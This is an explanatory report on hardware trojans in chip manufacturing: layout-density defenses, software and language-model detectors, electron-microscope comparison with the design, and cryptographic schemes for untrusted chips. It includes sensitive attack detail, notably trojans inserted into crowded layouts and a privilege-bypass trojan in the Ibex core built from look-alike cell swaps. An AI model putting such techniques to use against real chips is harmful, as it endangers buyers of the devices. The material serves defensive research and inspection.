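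The red team of three specialists had the complete layout and all the details of the process, as a foundry would. The organizers also told them which storage cells held sensitive data. They wrote 36 trojans to leak secrets, corrupt results or drain power, and each added less than 0.5% to the number of cells.

The defenders shrank the chips to leave less empty space, moved cells to break up the larger gaps, and filled other gaps with working parts that an attacker could not simply delete. Some also routed wires along longer paths to use up free tracks. The red team attacked each layout in three modes. The conservative mode left the existing cells unchanged, the moderate mode first removed parts the circuit could work without, and the aggressive mode could also rearrange the rest.

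Half of a blue team's score came from the quality of its layout, measured by power, area and timing, and half from security. The security half combined the amount of free space and free tracks with the outcome of the attacks. Gaps counted as exploitable if they had at least 20 adjacent free positions, roughly the room needed for an advanced version of the 2016 analog trojan. Lower scores were better for the defenders, and the attacks earned points as follows:

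| Outcome of the attack | Aggressive | Moderate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trojan did not fit | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| It fitted but broke manufacturing rules | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| It broke both kinds of timing limit | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| It broke one kind of timing limit | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| It caused lesser performance problems | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| No violations | 25 | 26 | 27 |

With the defenses in place, most attacks failed outright or broke manufacturing rules, and a single violation can make a chip unmanufacturable. The winning team removed every exploitable gap from a circuit called CAST, whose original layout filled only 53% of the available positions. The conservative and moderate attacks on the team's layout failed. The aggressive attack inserted a data-leaking trojan without breaking any manufacturing rule, although some timing or performance problem remained.

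In aggressive mode the red team could fit every trojan into every protected layout, usually with violations. No blue team eliminated all the free positions or tracks on any circuit, and Knechtel and colleagues consider a completely full layout impractical because the wires would no longer fit. Even layouts that were more than 90% full did not stop the attackers, contrary to earlier researchers' suggestion that trojans become impossible above a certain density.

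After the contest, the red team improved its methods and attacked the layouts of the top three teams again. With 36 trojans and three teams, there were 108 combinations:

| Result | Methods used in the contest | Improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| No violations, without manual repair | 1 | 18 |
| Manufacturing rules broken | 96 | 90 |
| Share that could reach zero violations with manual repair | about 45% | about 84% |

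The last row is partly an estimate, because the red team repaired only some of the layouts by hand and applied its success rate on those to the rest. The comparison also favors the attackers, because the defenders had finished and could not respond. The contest itself had favored the defenders, because the organizers did not let the red team develop its techniques while the blue teams were still adapting. The winning team's layouts, the hardest to attack in the contest, lost more of their advantage than the others did, which suggests that its defenses worked better against one set of attacks than against attacks in general.

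The protected chips were not much worse than the originals. Power use barely changed and most of the chips shrank, but the organizers had deliberately left the original layouts somewhat loose, so a company that already optimizes its designs should expect less favorable results. The main drawback was the labor. The four teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours, or about 140 per designer, on six circuits that are small by commercial standards. Of their 497 submissions, 250 were invalid, and every team had to fix the last violations by hand. The red team spent about 1,080 hours, mostly on methods it could reuse. Each attack took tens of minutes of computing, and the manual repairs took a few minutes on average.

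Nobody manufactured these chips. The teams used an academic description of a 7 nm process that resembles a commercial one, and the red team did not try to hide its trojans from later tests. The contest therefore shows that additions can fit into a crowded layout, but not that they would survive an inspection. Crowding may even help an inspector who compares the chip with the designer's layout, because an attacker who has to rearrange existing cells to make room creates many more differences than the trojan alone would.

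For rivals who build a machine together, the best use of a dense layout is probably to let either partner count the free positions in the agreed layout before production, without trusting the other. But a dense layout would not prevent the partner that runs the foundry from changing the doping of existing transistors.

### Software that reads the design

Language models and related software can look for trojans in the design files, without needing a chip. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, used a language model trained on hardware code to turn each design, and each line of it, into a list of numbers. They then trained smaller programs to separate trojans from normal code. The system's F1 score was 0.99 for detecting designs with trojans and up to 0.93 for finding the lines responsible. F1 combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its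 maximum is 1.

The test set inflates the first score. About 80% of the designs contained trojans, so a program that flagged every design would be right 80% of the time and miss no trojans, for an F1 score of about 0.89. Trojans are presumably very rare in real designs, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many more false alarms than real detections. In addition, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, generated all the trojans, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to that model's code as well as the signs of malicious code.

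Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, used no machine learning. They worked from a 2025 contest run by Cadence, a maker of chip design software, in which entrants had to find ten known types of trojan in netlists. They wrote roughly one rule for each type, based on the arrangement of its gates. The rules averaged 2.957 points out of 3 on designs with trojans, beat the top five teams, and processed all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute. They also beat a detector based on BERT, but BERT is a small language model from 2018, so this is little evidence of what current models could do.

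The ten rules found nearly every trojan in the contest, but this also shows a weakness in the test. If ten rules are enough, the trojans were easy to recognize, and the rules would not cover a new type that an attacker invented. Some of the rules also rely on the names of groups of wires, which a hostile supplier could change.

These programs are most useful against trojans in licensed blocks, which a comparison with the layout cannot reveal. A program that reads only the designer's files cannot find a trojan added at the foundry, because that trojan is never in those files.

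## Comparing finished chips with their design under the microscope

A laboratory can open a finished chip, photograph its circuits and compare the pictures with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. This can reveal a trojan that no test has triggered, because extra or altered gates are visible even when they are inactive. But the inspection usually destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample and has to infer what the remaining chips contain.

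### Stripping and photographing a chip

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware. For a chip, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Technicians remove the package, usually with acid, since most packages are plastic.
2. They often cut through one chip from top to bottom to see how thick each layer is and what it consists of.
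3. They strip another chip layer by layer, using chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, and try to stop each time before they damage the layer below.
4. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. One picture covers only a tiny area, so they take a grid of overlapping tiles.
5. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and picks out the wires, vias and cells.

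Someone who wants to copy the design must then rebuild the netlist from these pictures, but an inspector who already has the layout can skip that work. The NDIA working group described the inspector's task as comparing each photographed layer with the same layer of the design.

Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones. Uneven etching can leave residue on one part of a layer and eat through another, and two thin wires can look like one in a poor picture. Karadağ and colleagues report that, because of such errors, a perfect result takes several copies of the chip. The head of one commercial laboratory told the NDIA group that reconstructing a 14 nm design took one to five copies. An inspector who fills gaps in the pictures of one chip with pictures of another assumes that the two are identical, which would be false if the foundry had altered only some of the chips.

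### The 2023 trial

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) compared four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with their designs. They published their images and software because hardly any complete case studies were public. Thorben Moos, a team member, had designed the chips during doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the finished chips.

Nobody could add a trojan to these chips after manufacture, so Moos altered the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The inspectors had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were, just as they would if the chip rather than the layout had been altered.

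Moos made ten changes to each layout, at random positions. Six swapped a logic cell for a different one of the same size. The other four replaced a logic cell with a filler cell, which occupies a gap and does no logic, so to the inspectors the chip appeared to have a gate added in an empty space. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The inspectors milled and etched away the silicon underneath the chips' transistors and photographed the bottom layer, where all the cells are. This spared them from stripping the wiring one layer at a time. But the pictures don't show the upper wires, so the check would miss an attacker who only rerouted those.

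Software read the position and type of every cell from the layout, corrected for slight distortions in the joined pictures, and cut out a picture of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, it looked for vias, which appear as bright spots and would indicate a working cell. Where the layout showed a logic cell, it compared the picture with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

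| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms in that search | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms in that search | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
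| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three that they missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They also flagged 517 unchanged cells, so about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change. A person can look through pictures of 554 flagged cells, but at the 28 nm chip's rate of false alarms, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 24,500 false alarms. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. The team expected a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips to help.

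These chips were also very small. The 28 nm chip took about 37 hours of microscope time per square millimeter. If the time grows in proportion to the area, one microscope would need about five months for a 100 mm² chip.

The dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* suggests a way for partners to inspect each other's chips without handing over a full design. Its design files contain only the outlines of the cells, with anonymous labels marking cells of the same type. These are enough to run the comparison, but they don't show what any cell does or how the cells connect. The secrecy is partial, because an engineer who knows the foundry's cells could recognize many of them in the photographs.

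If the reference picture is taken from the chip itself, the software would not flag a change that the foundry had made identically to every copy of a cell, because all the copies would match. An inspector can avoid this by using the foundry's own drawings of its cells as the reference, if the foundry shares them and they are accurate.

### Cells that look alike

Moos chose the cells at random, but a real attacker would choose ones that are hard to tell apart. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 2023 pictures to find out how many such cells exist and whether better pictures would have prevented the misses.

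They compared types of cell instead of individual cells. For each type, they lined up 50 pictures and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then scored pairs of types by the share of vias that fall in the same places. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias to compare and 12 line up, so the score is 12/16 = 0.75. Identical patterns score 1. They scored only pairs with the same width and different logic, because a cell of another width wouldn't fit and a swap between cells with the same logic would change nothing.

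The standard cell libraries for all four processes contained pairs of cells that looked identical or nearly so. Most pairs were a function and its inverse. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. An XOR gate outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate does so when they match. At 28 nm, four buffer–inverter pairs and one XOR–XNOR pair had identical via patterns. The 90 nm library also had one identical XOR–XNOR pair. At 40 nm, the cell that always outputs 1 looked exactly like the cell that always outputs 0. The most similar pair at 65 nm, again XOR and XNOR, scored 0.97.

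Sharper images of the vias cannot distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the weakness is partly in the cell libraries and predict it will get worse at smaller nodes. The prediction is plausible, since newer processes force cells into more regular patterns, but it is based on a single 28 nm library. The 40 nm library had the fewest close look-alikes of the four, although it is newer than two of the others.

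The team also built a better detector. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it fitted its supposed type badly. The new software flags a cell only if some other type fits it better, so a speck of dust that makes a cell look unlike every type is less likely to raise an alarm. The team ran it on the cells that Moos had replaced:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of cell pairs | 0.35 | 0.373 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
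| Pairs with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed in 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Replaced cells missed in 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms in 2026 | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the inspectors had missed at 28 nm. False alarms fell at 90 and 28 nm but rose slightly at 40 nm and enormously at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks in the pictures for vias. (The paper's text reports a reduction at three nodes, but its figures show one at only two.) The older method handles pictures with such specks better, so the team recommends using both.

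The team could find every planted change because none happened to replace a cell with one that looks identical. They then designed a trojan that did. Its target was Ibex, a small processor core that normally stops ordinary programs from reading protected memory. They swapped two cells between inverter and buffer in a 28 nm version of the core, and three between XNOR and XOR in a 65 nm version. These swaps made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request, so any program could have read secret keys or bypassed the checks on the device's startup software. The replacement cells connect to the wiring at the same points as the originals, so no wire had to move.

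Nobody manufactured these processors, so the team relied on existing pictures of the same cell types, which is reasonable for a question about appearance. The result is less certain at 65 nm than at 28 nm, because at 65 nm no pair had identical vias and the new detector caught at least some swaps even between cells that looked very similar. But the detector's alarms about the three swapped cells would probably have gone unnoticed among thousands of false ones.

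This trojan has no trigger, so it is always on, and a tester would discover it within moments by running a program that tries to read protected memory. To hide the same effect behind a rare trigger, the attacker would need to replace many more cells, each with a look-alike in a useful place. Microscope inspection and ordinary testing can therefore each catch some trojans that the other misses, so a buyer has reason to do both.

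### Designing without the look-alikes

A designer can avoid the problem by telling the layout software not to use the look-alike cells. The foundry could still insert one, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, and the inspectors could see the difference. The team tried this on the 28 nm Ibex core by excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The layout grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%.

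These overheads are negligible, but the core was small and ran at only 50 MHz, so they might be larger in a design with tight timing. Designers need to examine each library only once. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to draw future libraries so that no two cell types have the same via pattern.

They use the word "indistinguishable" only for pictures of this kind and quality. The electron microscope methods that reveal doping-level trojans could in principle also separate cells that look the same in ordinary pictures, but the team expects that getting such pictures at uniform quality across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. Stripping the chip from the top to see its lowest metal layer would help with some pairs, but probably not with XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in identical positions.

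### Chips newer than 28 nm

Little public research covers the chips that matter most for AI. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers on chips dealt with nodes between 180 and 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers covered the newer transistor designs at 22 nm or below. They conclude that nobody can properly verify current nodes, which they consider a serious gap in supply chain security.

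That conclusion applies to published academic methods, and some laboratories can do more. The NDIA group described commercial work at 14 nm in 2017, and engineers in a US research program have stripped and photographed 10 nm chips, though uneven contrast made the wires hard for ordinary software to trace. Outsiders can't easily judge such work. Even in the open literature, Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results for only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because few teams had released their software or data.

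### How many chips to open

Suppose that a fraction p of the chips in a large batch contain a trojan, and that a laboratory opens k chips chosen at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of opening at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip in its sample, the laboratory needs to examine at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen chips, where p is the fraction of chips that are altered. If 1% are altered, it needs to examine 299.

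The NDIA group estimated in 2017 that one inspection would cost between $100,000 and $500,000, depending on the process and the complexity of the design. It put a 14 nm chip measuring 5 mm by 5 mm at about $200,000. No newer public estimate appears to exist. At those prices, a 95% chance of catching an altered chip would cost:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to open | Cost at $100,000 each | Cost at $500,000 each |
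|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| 50% | 5 | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 10% | 29 | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | $29.9 million | $149.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $299.5 million | About $1.5 billion |

If the foundry put the trojan into the masks for the whole batch, inspecting one chip is enough to find it. The NDIA group suggested opening one chip from each lot, a set of wafers that the foundry processes together. A single early inspection would not cover later production, because foundries replace worn masks and could alter the new ones. Altering the whole batch is the easiest attack, and a buyer can catch it cheaply. A foundry would probably need extra masks and special handling for a few wafers to put a trojan in only 1% of the chips, which is more trouble and leaves more traces in its records. Catching such a selective attack would cost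 the buyer tens of millions of dollars.

Larger chips would cost more to inspect. The NDIA group's rate for the 14 nm chip works out to $8,000 per square millimeter. At that rate, one inspection of an 800 mm² processor, about the size of the largest AI chips, would cost $6.4 million. Photographing only the bottom layer, as Puschner and colleagues did, should be much cheaper than examining every layer.

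The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognizes an altered chip. If the inspector does so only half the time, independently for each chip, the number needed at 1% rises from 299 to 598. If the trojan consists of perfect look-alikes, the inspector will miss it no matter how many chips are sampled.

Choosing the chips at random matters as much as how many are inspected. A foundry that picked the samples could hand over clean ones, and a partner that ran the laboratory could lie about what it found. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, outlines a procedure for people who don't trust each other. The manufacturer registers every chip in a public record. Random numbers from a public source then determine which chips are inspected, and the inspectors publish their results. The remaining chips are also assigned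 to buyers at random, so the manufacturer can't steer altered chips to a chosen victim. To catch lazy inspectors, the manufacturer can mix in altered chips and reveal which ones they were afterwards.

The workshop participants did not agree on a complete procedure. They could not say how an inspector would prove a finding after destroying the evidence, or how anyone would link a half-dissolved chip to its entry in the record. They also had no rule for cases where an inspector reports a trojan in a chip that is not on the manufacturer's list. One suggestion was to inspect the chips in public, like a vote recount.

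A trojan is easier to prove when it is in the masks, because every chip made from them has it and a second laboratory can confirm the finding on any other chip from the batch. It is hardest to prove when only a few chips are altered, because the next one opened will probably be clean, and nobody can then tell a false accusation from a true one. Two rivals could reduce this risk by having engineers from both sides present from the selection of the chips to the last photograph.

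If an inspection left the chip intact, the partners could repeat it and examine the chips they intend to use. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe X-ray methods that reconstruct a chip's wiring in three dimensions without destroying it, which they first tried on part of a 22 nm Intel processor. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the sharpest of these methods still depend on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Few laboratories have access to one, and a buyer with thousands of chips could not inspect them all this way.

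### The honest layout

Both studies assume that the layout contains nothing malicious. Puschner and colleagues state this at the outset, and Dorschel and colleagues specify that the assumption rules out disloyal employees at the design company, sabotaged design software and trojans in licensed blocks.

Partners who distrust each other can at least make sure that they are using the same layout, since each can keep a copy of the agreed file and compare it with the one sent to the foundry. They would still have to check that the agreed file is harmless. A microscope can't help with that, because a chip built from a layout containing a trojan will match that layout.

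The 2023 trial shows that the comparison depends on having a correct layout. The foundries had made all four chips correctly, but Moos had tampered with the layouts. The software flagged the same differences it would have flagged if the layouts had been right and the chips wrong, and the inspectors could not have told from the pictures which was the case.

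## Chips from untrusted makers checked by cryptography

Chips might still contain a trojan after testing and inspection under a microscope, so cryptographers have worked on ways to use them anyway. Their designs surround the untrusted chip with a small trusted circuit that checks its results, hides secrets from it, or does both. An older foundry that the buyer trusts can make the small circuit, while an advanced foundry makes the untrusted chip. In *Inspiring Trust in Outsourced Integrated Circuit Fabrication*, Garg presents this as another use for the low-end trusted foundry that split manufacturing needs to hide wires.

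### A fast chip that proves its results

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a device that pairs two ASICs, which are chips designed for one application. An advanced foundry that need not be trusted makes the prover, which does the computing. A trusted foundry makes the verifier, which is much slower. Each time the device runs, the prover returns a result and then responds to the verifier's queries about how it was computed. The verifier always accepts a correct result if the prover follows the procedure, and almost certainly rejects a wrong one.

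This protects the buyer even if no one finds the trojan. In the earlier lock example, the verifier would reject the false UNLOCK signal the first time the secret pattern triggered it, however rare that pattern was.

The verifier has to do this without repeating the whole computation; otherwise the buyer would not need the fast chip. With the software available in 2016, producing such a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as computing the result. Wahby and colleagues hoped that the technology gap between the two foundries would make up for this. By a standard rule of thumb, a chip's area shrinks with the square of the transistor's length and its energy use with the cube. They estimated that India's 800 nm technology was 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by area multiplied by energy.

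The method applies to computations that consist of layers of additions and multiplications, in which each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The chips work with remainders after division by a large prime number p, such as 2^61 − 1. A run goes as follows:

1. The prover receives the input, runs the computation and returns the output.
2. The verifier combines all the output numbers into a single weighted total. The weights depend on random numbers, which the verifier now sends to the prover.
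3. If the output is right, this total also equals a very long sum over values in the layer before. The two chips run a routine called a sum-check, which turns the claim about the long sum into a claim about one weighted total of that earlier layer.
4. They repeat the third step, layer by layer, until they reach the input.
5. The verifier already has the input, so it computes the last total itself. It accepts the output only if the totals match.

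As an example of a sum-check, suppose a prover must add up f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1. The true sum is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, but a dishonest prover claims 12. The verifier asks for the sum over b alone, written as a formula in a. The true formula is 5a + 3, which equals 3 at a = 0 and 8 at a = 1, for a total of 11. To match its claim of 12, the prover must send a different formula, such as 6a + 3.

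The verifier then picks a random value for a, say 10. The true formula gives 53 and the false one 63, so the prover now has to claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) is 63. It sends another false formula, such as 23b + 20. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, for which this formula gives 181. No sum remains, so the verifier calculates f(10, 7) itself, gets 111 and rejects the claim.

A false claim passes only if the verifier randomly picks a value where the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, and the curves in the real protocol agree at no more than two, while the verifier picks from about 2.3 × 10^18 values. The prover also must not know the values in advance. If it knew the verifier would pick a = 0, it could send the false formula 6a + 3 undetected, because both formulas equal 3 there.

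For a computation with d layers, G operations in each layer and |y| output numbers, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result is less than

(log₂|y| + 5 × d × log₂G) / p

with log₂|y| rounded up. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and as many outputs, this is (14 + 1,400) / 2^61, or about 6 × 10^−16. The bound holds however much computing power the prover has. Running this computation directly takes 20 × 16,384 = 327,680 operations. The verifier's work grows only with d × log₂G, here 280, plus the number of inputs and outputs.

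### When checking pays

Nobody manufactured the two chips. The team wrote complete designs, called Zebra, and simulated small versions. It estimated the costs of larger ones with a model that agreed closely with the simulations. The estimates assume a 350 nm trusted foundry and a 7 nm untrusted one. One test was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that appears in signal processing and some cryptography:

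| Points in the transform | 64 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's energy per transform (microjoules) | 381 | 2,734 | About 17,100 |
| Prover's energy per transform (microjoules) | 0.7 | 16 | 222 |
| Transforms per second | About 320,000 | 50,000 | About 7,500 |

On 1,024-point transforms, Zebra performs about as well as a trusted chip that does the whole computation itself, and it performs two to three times better on larger transforms. It also performs about twice as well on a common operation in elliptic-curve cryptography, provided that the device runs several hundred of these operations at once, all with the same secret number.

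These are favorable cases, and Wahby and colleagues describe the range in which Zebra has an advantage as narrow. The computation must have tens of thousands of operations, many of them multiplications, arranged in wide layers. Zebra performs poorly on programs full of comparisons, operations on single bits or memory lookups, which take far more steps when rewritten as additions and multiplications. Checking a password is a tiny program of this kind, so a designer should put the lock from the example on the trusted chip. Even where Zebra has an advantage, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the untrusted chip without a proof.

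The trusted foundry must also be more than a decade behind the untrusted one. Accredited American foundries make chips at 12 nm, so the gap in the United States is close to that minimum. A country whose foundries use much older technology would gain more.

The verifier also needs a set of questions for each run. Preparing them takes more work than the computation itself, so a trusted party has to do it in advance and deliver them on an encrypted hard drive. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. The team argued that the work becomes negligible if a few thousand verifiers share the same questions, and left it out of the comparison. Wahby, Ji and colleagues included this work when they evaluated a later design, Giraffe, in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, and still identified cases in which a separate prover is worthwhile.

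The foundry that makes the prover can be entirely dishonest and conspire with anyone outside the buyer's organization. The buyer still has to trust the design, the verifier's maker, and whoever joins the two chips and prepares the questions. The prover must have no connection to anything except the verifier. The proof can't keep the device working if the prover stops answering or keeps giving wrong answers.

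Later papers, including *SZKP* (Daftardar, Reagen and Garg, 2024) and *zkPHIRE* (2025), present chips designed to produce proofs faster. Faster proving probably does not change the verdict on Zebra's energy use, because the slow verifier accounts for about 99% of it. One multiplication at 350 nm takes about 1,000 times as much energy as one at 45 nm. A faster prover would help more when the two foundries' manufacturing technologies are closer and the prover uses a larger share of the energy.

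Faster proof checking would matter more. In 2016 the leading general-purpose proof software, libsnark, took 6 milliseconds to check a proof. The processor doing the check could run 16 million operations in that time, and libsnark could not handle computations much larger than that.

### Keeping secrets from the chip

A chip can leak a key even when the results it releases are correct. Suppose a trojan in the prover gives a bad proof whenever the next bit of the key is a 1. The verifier rejects every bad proof, so no wrong result gets out, but anyone who can see when the device fails can read the key bit by bit.

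Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues set out to prevent such leaks in *Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (2016). Their published version, *Secure Outsourcing of Cryptographic Circuits Manufacturing* (2018), defines a finished device as secure if an attacker who uses it learns nothing they could not have learned by using an ideal device that follows the design exactly. The team also described two compilers, procedures that turn any circuit into an equivalent one whose largest parts can go to untrusted makers.

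The compiler for a single outside maker combines proofs with encryption. A trusted part encrypts the input, and the untrusted chip computes on the encrypted data. Another trusted part checks the proof and recovers the result. Encryption hides the value of each key bit from the untrusted chip, so the chip's failures cannot depend on the key.

The theorem for this compiler holds even if every outside maker is dishonest. The buyer has to build the encoder, the checker, a source of random numbers and the memory in-house, although an outside maker can supply the memory if the trusted parts encrypt everything they store there. The encoder and checker grow with the number of inputs and outputs, not with the size of the circuit, so they can be much smaller than the chip they protect. But the method relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data and is far slower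 than ordinary computing. In 2018 Ateniese and colleagues knew of only one family of proof schemes with the properties they needed.

The compiler for several makers uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from data that none of them sees in full. To share a secret bit among three chips, for example, a trusted circuit gives two of them random bits and sets the third chip's bit so that the number of 1s is odd if the secret is 1 and even if it is 0. Any two of the bits look random. The chips can add shared bits without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them.

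Here at least one maker must be honest, but all the others may be dishonest and collude. The buyer builds the memory, any source of random numbers, and the circuits that split the inputs and recombine the results. In the version that needs only one honest maker, the splitting circuit grows with the number of multiplications in the original design, so the trusted part is not always small. That version also lets a dishonest maker stop the device. Another version guarantees a result, but only if most makers are honest.

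A requirement that at least one maker be honest suits rivals better than it suits an ordinary buyer. If two partners each make one of the chips, each knows that at least one maker, itself, is honest, and they don't have to agree on which one. They still need a splitting and recombining circuit that both trust, because it handles the secrets undivided.

Both theorems cover only trojans that communicate through the device's normal inputs and outputs, so a chip with a hidden antenna could still transmit any data it can read.

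### Testing that covers a limited number of uses

Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016), in *Private Circuits III*, gave testing a mathematical guarantee, even when one dishonest manufacturer makes all the untrusted chips. Their method, called testing amplification, works against trojans that wait for a secret input and against those that count runs:

1. The untrusted chips work in groups of three. A small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input into random-looking shares. The three chips compute the result by multiparty computation and exchange messages only through the master.
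2. Before the device goes into use, a trusted tester runs each group a random number of times, between 1 and t, and checks every chip's answers against the design.
3. The device contains λ groups that all compute the same thing, and the master outputs the majority result.
4. The owner uses the device at most n times, where n is much smaller than t.

An attacker can't send a secret pattern to any chip by feeding it to the finished device, because the master first turns the pattern into random-looking shares. The chips receive the same kind of data in tests and in use, so their inputs don't reveal whether they are being tested.

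A counter can still set off a trojan, but it has to run out after the tests end and within the next n uses. The manufacturer does not know when the tests will end, so the chance of this is at most n/t for one group. To corrupt the output, half the groups or more must fail during the same short period, and the chance of that is at most

(4n/t)^(λ/2), with λ/2 rounded up

With 1,000 uses, up to 4 million tests and five groups, the bound is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The bound also covers sabotage meant only to stop the device, because a trojan that shuts the chips down counts as a failure.

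The manufacturers of the untrusted chips may all be dishonest and conspire with one another, but the designer, the tester and the maker of the master must be honest, and the chips must have no hidden way to communicate. In 2020 Dziembowski and colleagues corrected an error in the statement of the paper's first theorem.

Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built a prototype with $120 of parts (*Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, 2018). It had one group of three programmable chips and a fourth as the master, and it encrypted data with the AES standard at up to 2.4 million bits a second. From this they estimated that a week of testing would allow a larger device, with 13 groups, faster connections and $640 of parts, to encrypt a billion bits with a 2^−89 chance of error. They calculated that chance directly instead of using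 the looser bound above.

The master would need the equivalent of only 337 gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit. An old foundry could easily make a circuit that small at a node such as 90 nm, where inspectors with microscopes found every change in the 2023 trial. Two rivals could each inspect a sample of the masters instead of trusting the maker.

The limit on use is harder to accept. By Bronchain and colleagues' speed estimates, the device would encrypt a billion bits in about half a minute, and the guarantee from a week of testing would then expire. Such a guarantee might be enough for a device that signs a few important messages a day, but not for a machine that computes continuously.

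### The same chip from two foundries

A buyer could instead order the same chip from two foundries and compare the outputs. Only the comparator then has to be trusted, and neither chip needs a new design. If either foundry is honest, a wrong output from the other will cause a mismatch. Wahby and colleagues object that there are so few advanced foundries that two might well conspire. In the lock example, both foundries could use the same secret pattern, and both chips would then open the lock without any mismatch. Comparing outputs also doesn't protect the key, because each chip holds all of it and either maker can arrange to leak it.

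In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues worked out how much testing can improve on plain comparison when the foundries conspire. If a buyer can run T tests on each chip, no scheme that only compares identical chips can reliably keep the share of wrong outputs much below 1/T. For example, suppose the trojans in two chips respond to the same one in 10 million inputs, and the buyer tests each chip on a million random inputs. The chance that no test finds a trojan is (1 − 10^−7)^2,000,000, or about 82%.

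They proved that a scheme with 12 copies reaches this limit, and conjectured that two copies are enough. The result requires chips that keep no memory between runs and inputs that are random and independent of one another. An attacker who can choose the inputs will send the secret pattern, so the result offers little assurance for a device such as a lock.

Dividing a secret among chips works better than copying it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a device, built from 120 off-the-shelf security chips, that generates keys and decrypts and signs messages. Each chip in a working group draws its own random share of the key, and no chip ever holds the whole key. The chips exchange hashes of the public values that correspond to their shares before revealing the values themselves. This prevents a dishonest chip from controlling the result by choosing its value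 after seeing the others. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is honest. The design added less than 1% to the computation for decryption and signing, far less than the general-purpose methods add, but it handles only key generation, decryption and signing.

Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of chips from k foundries is safe as 1 − q^k, where q is the chance that any one foundry's chips are compromised. If q is 10%, the chance is 99.9% with three foundries. The formula assumes that foundries are compromised independently, which is wrong if they buy the same licensed circuit block or answer to the same government. Bronchain and colleagues point out that there is also no accepted way to estimate q. Foundries that belong to rivals are probably more independent than any others a buyer could find.

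The approaches differ in what they require of the makers and in whether a trojan can shut the device down:

| Approach | Honest makers needed among the untrusted chips | What else the buyer must trust | Can a trojan stop the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier | None | Verifier, assembly, prepared questions | Yes |
| Proofs on encrypted data | None | Encoder, checker, random numbers, memory | Yes |
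| Multiparty computation | One | Splitting and recombining circuits, random numbers, memory | Yes, unless most makers are honest |
| Testing amplification | None | Master, tester | Very unlikely within the n uses |
| Key shares on many chips | One in each group | Software, the operator who picks the chips | Yes |
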